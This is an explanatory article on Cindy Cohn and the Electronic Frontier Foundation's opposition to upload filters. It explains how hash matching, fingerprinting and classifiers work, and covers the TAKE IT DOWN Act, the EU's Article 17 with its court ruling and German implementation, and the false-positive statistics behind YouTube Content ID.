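# Cindy Cohn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on upload filters and automated content moderation

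## How automated filters work and what Cohn and EFF object to

An upload filter is software that checks a user's post before or as it appears, and can block it. Large platforms use filters against copyright infringement, child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda and breaches of their own rules, because users upload far more than any staff could review. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write laws that require filters or make it risky for platforms to operate without them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group founded in 1990, campaigns against such laws.

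Cindy Cohn led EFF from 2015 to mid-2026. Before that she was its legal director and general counsel for fifteen years, according to EFF's staff page. Her successor is Nicole Ozer, who ran the technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California for two decades. EFF announced that Cohn was leaving to look for a job that would put her back in court "suing the government".

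Cohn is a litigator, and her statements on moderation are mostly about power and constitutional law, seldom about software. EFF's detailed work on filters comes mostly from her colleagues. Its legal director, Corynne McSherry, presented EFF's views to the House Judiciary Committee for its hearing on platforms' filtering practices (*Statement of Corynne McSherry*, 2018). McSherry and Jillian York, a specialist in moderation policy, wrote the 2019 post that Boing Boing (2019) called the best article on the subject to date. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow wrote much of EFF's material against the EU's copyright filters. An EFF post without Cohn's name on it gives the position of the organisation she ran, but she may not have written any of it.

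### One video, three filters

Suppose a journalist uploads a four-minute video about an extremist group. It includes thirty seconds of the group's recruitment film, which she shows to criticize it, and a commercial pop song plays in the background during the opening. A large platform may apply several kinds of filter to the file. Sartor and Loreggia (2020), in *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation*, a study for the European Parliament, describe how each one works.

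The simplest method is hash matching. A hash function turns the file into a short code, and the platform looks for that code in a database of codes from files that someone has already judged forbidden. An ordinary hash needs no threshold, because two codes either match or they don't. If someone compresses the recruitment film again or cuts a second from it, the code changes completely. So the journalist's video, which contains only an excerpt, gets through. If she had uploaded the whole film unaltered, as an archive of war crimes might, the platform would have blocked it. In 2020 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared a database of more than 200,000 codes from terrorist videos. Microsoft's PhotoDNA does the same job for known images of child abuse, but its codes tolerate small edits, so it is closer to the next method.

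A hash identifies a file and carries no information about who is posting it or why. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs Stanford's Program on Platform Regulation, made this point to Cohn on EFF's podcast, *How to Fix the Internet*. When the same image appears in a recruitment post and in a post against recruitment, she said, "the machines can't tell the difference". This limitation matters a good deal for terrorist footage but hardly at all for child abuse images, since no context makes them lawful.

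Fingerprinting would probably catch both the excerpt and the song. The software stores features of the content, such as the frequencies in a recording or the brightness and movement in a video, and compares them with a reference library. Most of those features remain when the colours, dimensions or format change. In YouTube's Content ID, the best-known system of this type, copyright holders supply reference files, YouTube scans uploads against them, and the holders choose whether to block a matching video, track it or earn money from it.

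Someone now has to decide how many seconds of a work, and how close a likeness, count as a match. If the system ignores anything under three minutes, pirates will upload films in pieces. If it reacts to ten seconds, it will catch the journalist and many reviewers and parodists, because people review or parody a work by quoting short pieces of it. Even when the system correctly detects the song in her video, it can't tell from the audio whether she bought a licence or whether copyright law lets her use the song without one, because that depends on contracts and the purpose of the use.

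Unlike both of these methods, a classifier doesn't need an earlier copy to compare against. Developers train it on a large set of posts that people have labelled, say as hate speech or not, and it then estimates how likely a new post is to break the rule. For the journalist's video, the platform would first turn the soundtrack into text and then score the words and pictures. Facebook built Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, which assesses a post's images, text and comments together for violence, hate, nudity, drugs and so on. The company picks the score at which the software removes a post or passes it to a person. A video full of extremist slogans may well score high, and the journalist repeats those slogans while condemning them.

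At a given level of technical quality, Sartor and Loreggia explain, a platform that moves the threshold to let through fewer bad posts will also wrongly reject more good ones. For example, a platform could get rid of ethnic hate speech by blocking every post with words that may refer to ethnicity, but it would also block posts against racism. A neural network's decisions also come without reasons that a person could use, so a user who asks why her post was removed may get no real answer.

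Models have improved since 2020 and can now often tell condemnation from endorsement. But even a better model can't determine facts that the post doesn't contain, such as whether the person in an intimate photograph agreed to its publication.

### Filters by choice, by law and by pressure

Sartor and Loreggia conclude that the law should not discourage filtering, because online communities of any size need it. EFF is more reserved, and its objection depends a good deal on who decided to install the filter.

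EFF accepts that companies generally have a First Amendment right to filter voluntarily, but it argues about how they should use that right. In a January post, EFF (2018) wrote, "Just because companies can act as judge and jury doesn't mean they should." It asks platforms to keep speech online until a human has reviewed it and to use software to flag content. It allows narrow exceptions, for instance for content that is illegal in every context, which includes child abuse images and very little else.

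EFF also opposes some scanning that companies choose to do voluntarily. When Apple planned to scan images on people's phones and check them against a database, EFF hired a plane to fly a protest banner over the company's headquarters, Cohn told Nilay Patel in *Government surveillance, Elon Musk, and free speech*, an April 2022 episode of The Verge's Decoder podcast.

A filter mandate is a law that requires filtering, either explicitly or because a platform has no other way to avoid liability. It differs from a voluntary filter constitutionally and also in practice, because a company can't switch off a legally required filter that makes too many mistakes. The usual example is Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which makes platforms liable for users' infringements unless they have made "best efforts" to keep specified works off their sites.

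Other laws don't mention filters, and a platform could in principle obey them without one, but they set a deadline or a penalty that makes filtering the safe choice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is a current American example. It covers intimate images, including AI-made fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Once a person asks a platform to remove such an image, the platform has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this on 19 May 2026, after sending reminders to fifteen companies, including Alphabet and X (FTC 2026). The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation and notes that the Act covers websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, a very wide class.

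Supporters of the Take It Down Act have a serious reason for backing it. The bill followed a case in which students used "nudify" tools to turn their classmates' public photos into explicit fakes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. The families went to a congressional hearing and asked for a federal law. When enforcement began, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "In the age of AI, anyone can be targeted," and presented the Act as a tool for families and for protecting minors. Congress passed it with overwhelming bipartisan support, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

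In its review of 2025, EFF agrees that the images are a serious problem and notes that 48 states already have criminal laws against spreading them, but it objects to the Act's removal procedure. The removal rule could cover any image with intimate or sexual content, which is broader than the definitions elsewhere in the law. It doesn't penalise false requests or protect a platform that refuses a request it believes was made in bad faith. A small site can't investigate a request within 48 hours. EFF and eleven other organisations wrote to the Senate with their concerns, but Congress made none of the changes they wanted. Critics also worry about who will send the requests. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," in remarks quoted on Goldman's blog.

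The penalty gives platforms a strong incentive to delete posts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a post is worth five dollars to the platform, a generous estimate, and only one in a hundred of the valid requests it ignores leads to a penalty. Ignoring a valid request then costs about $531 on average. The platform saves money by deleting the post if there is even a 1% chance that the request is valid, so it would delete even when it is 98% sure that the request is bogus. These figures are invented apart from the penalty, and a company with a reputation to protect may value its users' posts at more than five dollars. Still, the incentive to delete too much is hard to avoid. Sartor and Loreggia, who favour filtering, warn that badly drafted regulation can lead platforms to filter too much.

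Software cannot detect from an image that the person in it did not consent, so that information has to come from the request. Once a platform has accepted the request, hash matching is the obvious way to find identical copies, but the platform then removes a copy in a news report along with the one on a revenge site. Before enforcement began, EFF wrote that the law "could lead to the use of automated filters". That remains a forecast until platforms publish what they removed and how they found it.

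### Cohn's own argument

Cohn's best-known writing on moderation grew out of the fight over neo-Nazi websites. In *Bad Facts Make Bad Law*, an essay for a Georgetown law journal, Cohn (2018) called 2017 "a banner year for platform censorship". Companies had added rules, adjusted algorithms that outsiders could not see and removed content that was offensive but legal. They acted mostly on users' complaints about other users, and on algorithms that tracked those complaints. She granted that the feeling behind the public pressure was understandable after a year of neo-Nazi violence partly organised online. But the demands for removal also hit people of colour and other marginalised groups who had nothing to do with that dispute. A system that counts complaints works against anyone whom enough users report. Cohn adapted the essay from EFF blog posts, and in her author's note she credits the good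 ideas to her colleagues.

Cohn returned to the theme in Wired in August 2019, when mass shooters had been posting their screeds on the message board 8chan and many people wanted it shut down. Techdirt's *Be Careful What You Wish For* quotes the article at length. Cohn argued against two remedies, forcing such sites offline and weakening Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. She cited cases in which rules against violence or hatred had been used against the wrong people. YouTube had taken down Syrian channels that documented human rights violations, and Facebook had removed Black Americans' discussions of the racism they had met, treating them as hate speech. Neither remedy is a filter, but the argument about liability also applies to filters, because a platform that must pay for each bad post it misses has a strong reason to let software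 remove too much.

These cases don't show how often such mistakes happen or who they affect most. Cohn said on Decoder that censorship affects far more marginalised people worldwide than people who already have the megaphone, and that the press hears mainly about "four or five conservative people". She gave no count in that answer. Keller offered slightly firmer evidence on the EFF podcast, where she referred to a growing body of research that finds automated moderation makes more mistakes with speakers of African-American English.

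Cohn was blunter about regulation with Patel than she had been with Keller. She told Patel that she didn't think any regulatory structure for content moderation could comply with the First Amendment, or at least none of the proposals she had seen by then. She said anti-discrimination law under the Fourteenth Amendment might offer a way to regulate, though a difficult one. She also meant her objection to apply to "must-carry" laws, which penalise platforms for taking posts down. Florida and Texas had passed such laws, and EFF had taken part in the case that won an injunction against Florida's.

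Cohn sounded more open to legislation when she and Keller discussed European rules that would make platforms explain removals and hear appeals. She said the lack of transparency and due process was a major reason why companies "not only get it wrong but then double down on getting it wrong". Keller replied that such duties could give the largest firms, which can afford them, an advantage over smaller rivals. Cohn called this a tremendously important point, but she didn't want to exempt small firms entirely, and she spoke of "a middle path" between European regulation and American laissez-faire.

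The two positions are in some tension. They would be consistent if she objects to governments deciding what must stay up or come down but minds much less when they regulate procedure, though she did not make that distinction with Patel. She has repeatedly argued for a different remedy, more competition, and in March 2026 she was still telling Jon Stewart on *The Daily Show* that the answer to social media's dictators was "to get rid of the dictators", according to TheWrap's *Cindy Cohn Warns Jon Stewart* (2026).

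### From "temporary" to "permanent"

EFF's view of automation itself has changed in the meantime. Platforms had been using AI to find extremist content since about 2017, and in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. That figure doesn't show how much of the removed content was journalism or evidence. When the pandemic kept human moderators from working as usual, YouTube, Twitter and Facebook announced that they would rely more on automated tools.

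EFF replied in April 2020 with *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. "Automated technology doesn't work at scale," it wrote, and for some languages it barely worked at all. EFF credited YouTube with issuing strikes only where it had high confidence of a violation, and Twitter with sticking to temporary suspensions. It asked the platforms to commit publicly and immediately to restoring and expanding human review once the crisis had eased. Until then, it said, notice, appeals and the transparency that the Santa Clara Principles call for would matter more than ever. It warned that "protocols adopted in times of crisis often persist when the crisis is ..." In a later post, EFF complained that Facebook had still not made clear whether the change was temporary.

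By July 2026, in the first part of a two-part series, EFF was describing automated moderation as "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online" and asking under what conditions companies should use it. EFF granted that the software spares human moderators, who are often badly paid and whose work damages their mental health, from some of the worst material. But it added that the people who train the models see much the same material. It also granted that models could become more precise over time and so reduce wrongful removals, but said "the jury is still out" on whether they will.

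York and McSherry had already written in EFF's 2019 post, *Content Moderation is Broken. Let Us Count the Ways*, that automation protects workers, but they worried that it would make the process more secretive and that its false positives might never come to light. That worry remains in 2026, as does the complaint that companies have yet to deliver most of the safeguards civil society asked for. The new concessions are that automation is here to stay and that it might one day make fewer mistakes. The 2020 demand that platforms bring back human review no longer appears.

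## Article 17: how an EU liability rule leads to filters, and whom it favours

Until 2019, a European platform that hosted a pirated song was usually safe from liability if it didn't know about the song and removed it promptly once the copyright holder complained. The E-Commerce Directive, which set this rule, also barred member states from giving platforms a general duty to look for infringements. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive (Article 13 in the drafts) changed the rules for services, such as YouTube and TikTok, whose main purposes include giving the public access to large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users, and that organise and promote it for profit.

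### How the rule works

Once the journalist's video, with the pop song in its opening, is online, Article 17 treats the platform itself as communicating the song to the public. The platform therefore needs permission from whoever owns the song, and it can't rely on the old protection for hosts. If it has a licence, the licence also covers the journalist, as long as she isn't acting commercially or doesn't earn significant revenue from the video.

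Without a licence, the platform is liable unless it can show that it did all of the following:

- made "best efforts" to get one;
- made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep the song off its service, if the owner had supplied the information necessary to recognise it;
- removed the song quickly after a properly supported notice, and made best efforts to prevent anyone from uploading it again.

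How much effort is enough depends on the service's size and audience, the kind of works people upload, and the cost of suitable tools.

Other paragraphs of Article 17 protect users. Cooperation between platforms and copyright holders must not keep lawful uploads offline, and every member state must let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The article must not lead to general monitoring, a duty to check everything users post. Users can complain about a removal, and a person has to review the decision. They can also turn to an out-of-court body or a judge.

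The word "filter" appears nowhere in Article 17. The 1709 Blog (2018) reported that in October 2018, as negotiators prepared to settle the text, Cory Doctorow asked them on EFF's behalf to drop the article. Its supporters were telling politicians that it didn't mean filters. EFF (2018) responded in November with a list of "Frequently Obfuscated Questions". EFF conceded that the European Parliament's version, which came from the German MEP Axel Voss, no longer mentioned filters, but said that version created "a liability system that can only be satisfied with filters".

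EFF's reasoning is mainly about volume. It put YouTube's intake at 300 hours of video a minute. Keeping up would require 18,000 people watching at all times, or about 76,000 employees on forty-hour weeks, and none of them would have time to consider whether a clip was a parody. EFF also considered whether platforms could make users promise to cover any damages. A platform would then have to know who all its users were and sue them to get its money back.

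Article 17 also leads to filters for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on the numbers. The duty concerns specific works, but a platform can't keep a particular song off its service without comparing every upload with it. The German government more or less accepted this in March 2019. Techdirt's *German Government Confirms That Article 13 Does Mean Upload Filters* (2019) reports that Christian Lange, a junior justice minister, told a member of parliament that platforms would probably have to take "algorithmic measures" with large volumes of data.

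### What supporters wanted

Supporters of Article 17 complained of a "value gap", which Agence Europe's *European Commission copyright guidelines on filtering measures* describes as the difference between what platforms earn from protected content and what creators receive. Under the old rules, a record label could refuse a licence if it thought a platform's offer was too low, but users would go on uploading its songs. The label then had to send a notice for each copy while the platform sold advertising. The label had little bargaining power, because the platform could have most of the music without a deal. Making the platform liable gives it a reason to negotiate.

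The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) later summarised the lawmakers' reasons in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). Content-sharing services had become a main way to access content online, and lawmakers thought a special liability rule was needed to develop a fair licensing market.

Supporters could also point to the protections users gained. Before the Directive, the exception for parody, caricature and pastiche was optional, and only nine member states had fully adopted it. By June 2024, 23 of the 26 member states that had implemented the Directive had fully adopted the exception, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17 - five years later*. The post gives much of the credit to Article 17's opponents, because lawmakers added safeguards to overcome their resistance.

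EFF called the promise of more income for creators speculative. It said that if Europe wanted Google to pay them more, Europe should pass a directive that set a higher price through collective licensing. Such a directive would have addressed creators' pay directly, but it would also have taken away copyright holders' freedom to refuse a licence, which Article 17 preserves.

It is still unclear whether creators have gained. Kluwer Copyright Blog found that neither platforms nor rightsholders' organisations had commented publicly on this, and inferred from their silence that the effect was probably limited. In June 2026 the European Writers' Council, in its *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026), told the member states and the Commission, "Thanks for nothing!" It was criticising the whole Directive, which also contains rules on text and data mining, so its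 criticism is weak evidence about Article 17.

### The Commission's guidance and the Court's ruling

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 7 June 2021 to pass theirs. When the Commission consulted on how to implement Article 17, EFF asked it to state explicitly that the article should never lead to upload filters, and to spare smaller companies a disproportionate burden. The Commission published its guidance three days before the deadline.

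The general principle of the Commission's guidance was close to what users' groups wanted. Platforms should automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads, and the rest should go online, with a human review if the copyright holder objects. But *European Commission: Guidance on Article 17* (Cabrera Blázquez, 2021) describes an exception that the Commission added. Copyright holders may "earmark" works whose unauthorised appearance online could cause them significant economic harm, such as unreleased films or highlights of a recent match. Platforms must take particular care with uploads that contain earmarked works, which may include a rapid human check before publication. A platform that ignores the earmark is presumed not to have made its best efforts.

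EFF welcomed the Commission's lower standard for smaller platforms and its statement that no particular technology is compulsory. But it found the guidance disappointing on over-removal, which it considered the crucial point, and it expected platforms to meet the demand for extra care by filtering. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* went further, warning that copyright holders might earmark nearly everything, because they could justify an earmark just by claiming that harm "could" follow. A platform that couldn't afford to have people check all those uploads would block them automatically. Legrand (2021) reported that GESAC, which represents authors' societies, instead objected that the Commission had gone beyond the Directive, and wanted member states to stick to the Directive's text.

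Meanwhile Poland had asked the CJEU to annul Article 17, arguing that it forced platforms to filter without adequate safeguards for free expression. The Parliament and the Council denied that the liability rule limited users' freedom of expression, and said that if it did, the lawmakers were not responsible. In April 2022 the CJEU rejected both arguments. The Court said that once a platform has the necessary information from copyright holders, it must in practice review uploads before they appear, and that depending on the number and type of files, it must use automatic tools to do so. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to such tools.

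The Court upheld the article all the same. Poland had proposed keeping only the duties to seek a licence and to remove works after a notice. The judges accepted that this would restrict speech less, but found that it would not protect copyright as effectively. They also found the safeguards sufficient, and relied heavily on the article's wording, which requires platforms only to make their best efforts to block infringing works but prescribes a specific result for lawful uploads, which must stay available. A filter that might not "distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is therefore incompatible with freedom of expression.

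The ban on general monitoring remains, though it is narrower than its name suggests. Platforms may have to scan every file for a match, but the law can't require them to block content if they would need to make an "independent assessment" of its legality.

EFF gained a good deal from the ruling. The EU's highest court had confirmed that Article 17 requires filters in practice and that they interfere with free expression. Platforms could now argue that they only have to filter in obvious cases, and EFF thought several countries might have to rewrite their laws. But EFF lost on the main question, because the Court upheld Article 17 and left the filters in place. EFF complained that the Court gave platforms no criteria for deciding when to block and "side-stepped the core issue" of whether anyone can reasonably use automated tools for this purpose at all.

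EFF's complaint seems fair. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect* (Brieske and Peukert, 2022) points out that by 2021 both the Commission and the Court's Advocate General had accepted that no available technology could judge, to the standard the law requires, whether an upload was infringing. Taken literally, the Court's test would therefore have ruled out every filter, yet the same judgment found filters unavoidable. The workable reading is that software may block a whole film or an unaltered song, where a lawful use is unlikely, but must let doubtful cases through. The judgment leaves national lawmakers, courts and the platforms to decide which cases are doubtful.

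### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany had already set numerical limits on automatic blocking. Under its law, in force since August 2021, a platform may not automatically block an upload that uses less than half of someone else's work and combines it with other material, if the use is minor or the user has flagged it as lawful. A use is minor if it earns little or no money and contains at most 15 seconds of audio or video, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image.

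If the journalist's video contains twelve seconds of the pop song and earns her next to nothing, it goes online even though the filter has found a match. The platform informs the copyright holder, who can complain, and the video normally stays up until a person has decided on the complaint. The platform also pays a collecting society for such uses. If the song runs for twenty seconds, the platform must tell her during the upload that it is about to block the video and let her flag it as lawful. She would need a legal ground, such as quotation, which background music may not have. Users who repeatedly flag videos wrongly lose the option for a while.

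The law makes exceptions for valuable material. A "trustworthy" copyright holder can have an upload blocked at once, after a person has reviewed it and declared that it substantially harms the work's exploitation. Clips from unreleased films and live broadcasts can be blocked automatically until the first showing has ended. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's post on the guidance, this is more proportionate than earmarking, because few people have time to make a parody of a match while it is still being played.

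In *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021), Julia Reda and Joschka Selinger of the German civil liberties group GFF count the exception for first showings among the law's shortcomings. They still think the law gives parody, remix and quotation a robust minimum of protection. They warn that this protection does not help when someone falsely claims to own a work, because the filter depends on the information copyright holders supply.

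Reda and Selinger reported that only a few member states had implemented Article 17 before Germany did, and that their laws restated it almost word for word. In such a country the journalist formally has the same right to keep a lawful video online, but the platform chooses how many seconds of the song trigger a block, and she may learn the limit only when it blocks her. She then has to complain and wait, which matters if her video is about this week's news. Since 2022 national courts have had to interpret these laws in line with the CJEU's judgment, but that helps her only if her case reaches court.

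Germany's law is detailed, but Brieske and Peukert found few early changes in the documents platforms publish for users. They collected 514 documents from eight platforms between July and November 2021, including terms of service, copyright guidelines and complaint forms. Published terms don't show how a filter behaves, and the study ended less than four months after the law took effect.

### Who can afford a filter

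EFF's other objection is that a filter mandate protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. In 2018 EFF called the draft a "multi-hundred-million-dollar tax on growth" that would keep European firms from ever challenging the American giants. The best-known figure behind such claims comes from Google, which says in *YouTube's approach to copyright* that it has invested more than $100 million in developing Content ID.

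A newcomer can, however, license a fingerprinting service instead of building its own Content ID. The best known, Audible Magic, advertises "Affordable and Effective Solutions for Any Size Platform" in *Copyright Compliance for UGC Platforms*. Reported prices vary widely. Techdirt's *There Was Heavy Tech Lobbying On Article 13* cites a medium-sized file host that paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month in 2011 and later negotiated a lower rate. A mid-sized streaming company told Techdirt of quotes between $30,000 and $60,000 a month. An estimate of €900 a month also circulated, but CopyBuzz noted that it covered only audio, and at most 5,000 files a month. When SoundCloud was five years old, its users uploaded twelve hours of audio every minute, which at four minutes a song would have used up that allowance in about half an hour.

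These prices are old and partly second-hand, but they give an idea of the scale. If dollars and euros are treated as equal, $10,000 to $60,000 a month is between 1% and 7% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 million. That is far below EFF's figure of hundreds of millions, but it could still use up a young company's profit. Besides buying the licence, the company has to seek permission from copyright holders and pay people to review complaints. A tool that recognises audio and video is also of little use to a service for photographs or text.

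Article 17(6) gives some newcomers lighter duties. A service that has been available in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million only has to seek licences and remove works after a notice. If it has more than five million monthly visitors, it must also try to stop re-uploads, which in practice probably means using a filter. The lighter duties end after three years, even if the service is still small. It must then rely on the general rule that its duties should be proportionate to its size and to the cost of the tools.

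The largest platforms had few new filters to buy. Of the eight platforms that Brieske and Peukert studied, all except Twitter already mentioned automated copyright matching before the German law took effect, including Rumble, a smaller rival of YouTube. TikTok seemed to be still setting up its system for Article 17 during the study. Defenders of the article can fairly say that it mostly wrote existing practice into law. But this also supports a modest version of EFF's claim, since a duty favours incumbents when complying costs them less than it costs their challengers.

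It is unclear how much Article 17 favours them. A 2024 Kluwer Copyright Blog post concluded that the rule had not led social media platforms to use automated detection more widely, which suggests that it has not forced many firms to buy filters. But the post doesn't measure market entry. Testing EFF's forecast would require counting the European platforms that started, grew or closed before and after 2021, and separating the effect of Article 17 from other causes. The costs show that a barrier exists, but without such a test there is no good evidence that it has kept anyone out.

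### The 2026 review

The Directive allowed the Commission to begin its evaluation from June 2026. On 18 May the Commission issued a call for evidence on how the 2019 rules had worked, including whether they had improved licensing and made the copyright market fairer, according to *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). The call closed on 25 June, and an external study and a survey are also to support the review, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission launches copyright consultation focused on AI*.

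Political attention has moved away from Article 17. Szczepanski's *Copyright: Brussels Avoids a Controversial Reopening of the 2019 Directive* (2026) reported that the Commission preferred a separate "targeted initiative" to reopening the Directive, which it had fought hard to pass. The Commission's autumn consultation (*La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, 2026) ran until 3 November and covered generative AI, online piracy of content such as live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. Article 17 was not among the topics, although piracy of live events is close to the problem that earmarking was meant to solve. Two weeks after the consultation closed, Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright rules for the age of AI (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). As of early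 December, the Commission does not appear to have published its evaluation of the Directive.

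## How often filters remove lawful speech

In the summer of 2018, while the European Parliament was still amending the text that became Article 17, critics circulated a simulation by the security expert Alec Muffett. He assumed that a filter sorted 99.5% of uploads correctly and that one upload in 10,000 infringed copyright. Out of ten million uploads, the filter caught about 1,000 infringing ones and flagged about 50,000 lawful ones. CopyBuzz's *Article 13* concluded that no company's staff could check so many flags, so platforms would block whatever the filter caught and leave users to complain.

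### Why the base rate matters

Muffett's result follows from a short formula. Let p be the base rate, the share of all uploads that break the rule. Let s be the share of those violations that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of acceptable uploads that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of flagged uploads that really break the rule, is then:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

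Suppose a filter checks ten million uploads, flagging 99% of those that infringe and 1% of those that don't. The share of flagged uploads that actually infringe depends on how many of the ten million do.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 495,000 | 95,000 | 84% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row and wrongly flags nearly 100,000 uploads each time. But the ratio of correct to wrong flags falls from about five to one when 5% of uploads infringe to about one to ten when 0.1% do. According to Techdirt's *A Numerical Exploration Of How The EU's Article 13 Will Lead To*, Muffett found that a filter with 98.5% accuracy flags as many lawful uploads as infringing ones when about one upload in 67 infringes.

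Outsiders rarely know the base rate. A platform can count its flags, but estimating the base rate requires checking a random sample of uploads by hand, including those the filter let through. Muffett assumed both his base rate of one in 10,000 and his error rate. In the separate debate about scanning private messages for child abuse images, academics predicted millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replied that critics had once said the same of PhotoDNA, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". This is an assertion by a supporter of scanning, but it is consistent with the formula. If software that looks for known images wrongly flags one acceptable upload in a million, then even at Muffett's base rate it produces about 990 correct flags and ten wrong ones.

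Kayyali (2025) warns in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that a platform that calls a classifier "99% accurate" may mean any of several measures. At Muffett's base rate, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

With copyright, as with the journalist's pop song, a correct match can still be a legal mistake. The copyright policy site Infojustice lists three ways filters fail, and the software misidentifies the content in only one of them. Its examples of failures despite a correct match include political speech that a filter censored because music by 2Pac and Marvin Gaye was playing in the background. A single false positive rate can therefore be misleading. A fingerprinting system may almost never flag a silent holiday video but almost always flag a review that quotes a song. Reviewers would then bear most of the errors, even if the average rate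 were low.

Sometimes the ownership claim itself is false. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026), Media Nov Records got YouTube to remove Samantha Shokin's own recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. The company later withdrew its claim. If a filter is loaded with a false claim like this, it will enforce the claim against every matching upload.

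### What YouTube's dispute figures leave out

YouTube publishes more about its copyright filter, Content ID, than most platforms do about theirs. In 2025 it processed about 2.5 billion Content ID claims, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. About 8.7 million claims therefore failed, or 0.35% of the total.

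Some of those 8.7 million claims may have been valid, because an uploader also wins if the rightsholder doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days and the claim expires, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. The bigger uncertainty is about the 99.5% of claims that uploaders didn't dispute. YouTube has treated the low dispute rate as a sign that errors are rare. EFF called that idea "laughable" when YouTube published its first figures in 2021, because many uploaders are afraid to dispute claims.

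EFF had set out the reasons a year earlier in *Unfiltered*, a white paper on Content ID. According to EFF, a disputed claim goes first to the rightsholder who made it. If the rightsholder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The rightsholder must then either drop the claim or send a formal takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A notice removes the video and puts a "strike" on the channel. An uploader who gets three strikes within 90 days can lose the channel and every video on it. To contest the notice, the uploader must provide contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.

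Even copyright lawyers have found the dispute process confusing. New York University's law school posted a panel discussion in which two music experts played parts of songs to show how they analyse similarity, and Content ID flagged it. The school's specialists were certain the video was lawful, but they couldn't find out whether the school would lose its channel if it fought the claims to the end and failed. They held off, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

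Filters also lead creators to change videos before any claim is made. Harry Brewis, a video essayist, re-edited a two-and-a-half-hour review of an animated series until no clip in it ran longer than five seconds. This took a week and a half, and he paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips. Todd Nathanson, who reviews hit songs, doesn't dispute claims and lets the record labels take the advertising money. EFF's *Unfiltered* is good evidence of why people don't dispute claims, but its case studies cover only three established YouTubers, so it can't reliably show how many lawful videos are affected. An error rate of one in a thousand among the undisputed claims in 2025 would mean 2.5 million mistakes, and a rate of one in twenty would mean about 125 million.

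Some of YouTube's other figures are more favourable to the software. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of the removals rightsholders requested through YouTube's web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. The form attracts more abuse, and YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of the requests were probably false claims of ownership. But people may also be more likely to contest the removal of a video than the loss of a share of its advertising revenue.

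### Blocked videos and lost revenue

Rightsholders chose to earn money from over 90% of Content ID claims in 2025. If the journalist uploaded her video with the pop song to YouTube, it would most likely stay online and the label would collect the advertising revenue. EFF objects to this as well, because the law doesn't require a critic to pay the owner of the work she criticises. Losing that revenue matters to someone who makes a living from her videos, but the public can still watch them.

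This distinction is the main reason Kluwer Copyright Blog, in its 2024 look back at Article 17, called over-removal "a real problem, but an extremely marginal one". Uploaders used YouTube's fast-track appeal for blocked videos 94,343 times in the second half of 2023. About 45% of those appeals failed, which leaves some 50,000 unjustified blocks. The post divided these by all 1.02 billion claims in the period to get a "false positive rate" of 0.005%.

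That figure isn't the false positive rate in the formula, which would need the number of lawful uploads as its denominator. It also isn't the share of blocks that were wrong, because most of the billion claims blocked nothing. If a tenth of the claims led to blocks, the figure rises to about 0.05%, and it still counts only people who appealed by one route and won. Still, the post's author, who had argued after YouTube's first report that overblocking was real, changed his emphasis as more data came in. Wrongful blocks could be ten times as common as successful appeals and still affect only a small fraction of the videos that Content ID matches.

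Researchers outside the platforms have also tried to measure removals. In *Mandate to overblock*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) checked which of 83,676 YouTube videos from German and French channels had disappeared by 2022. The videos came from a sample that other researchers had collected in 2019, before Article 17 took effect. YouTube labelled many of the missing videos only "unknown" or "account deleted", so Dergacheva and Katzenbach counted such a video as copyright-related if it belonged to a category that attracts many copyright complaints, such as music, film or gaming.

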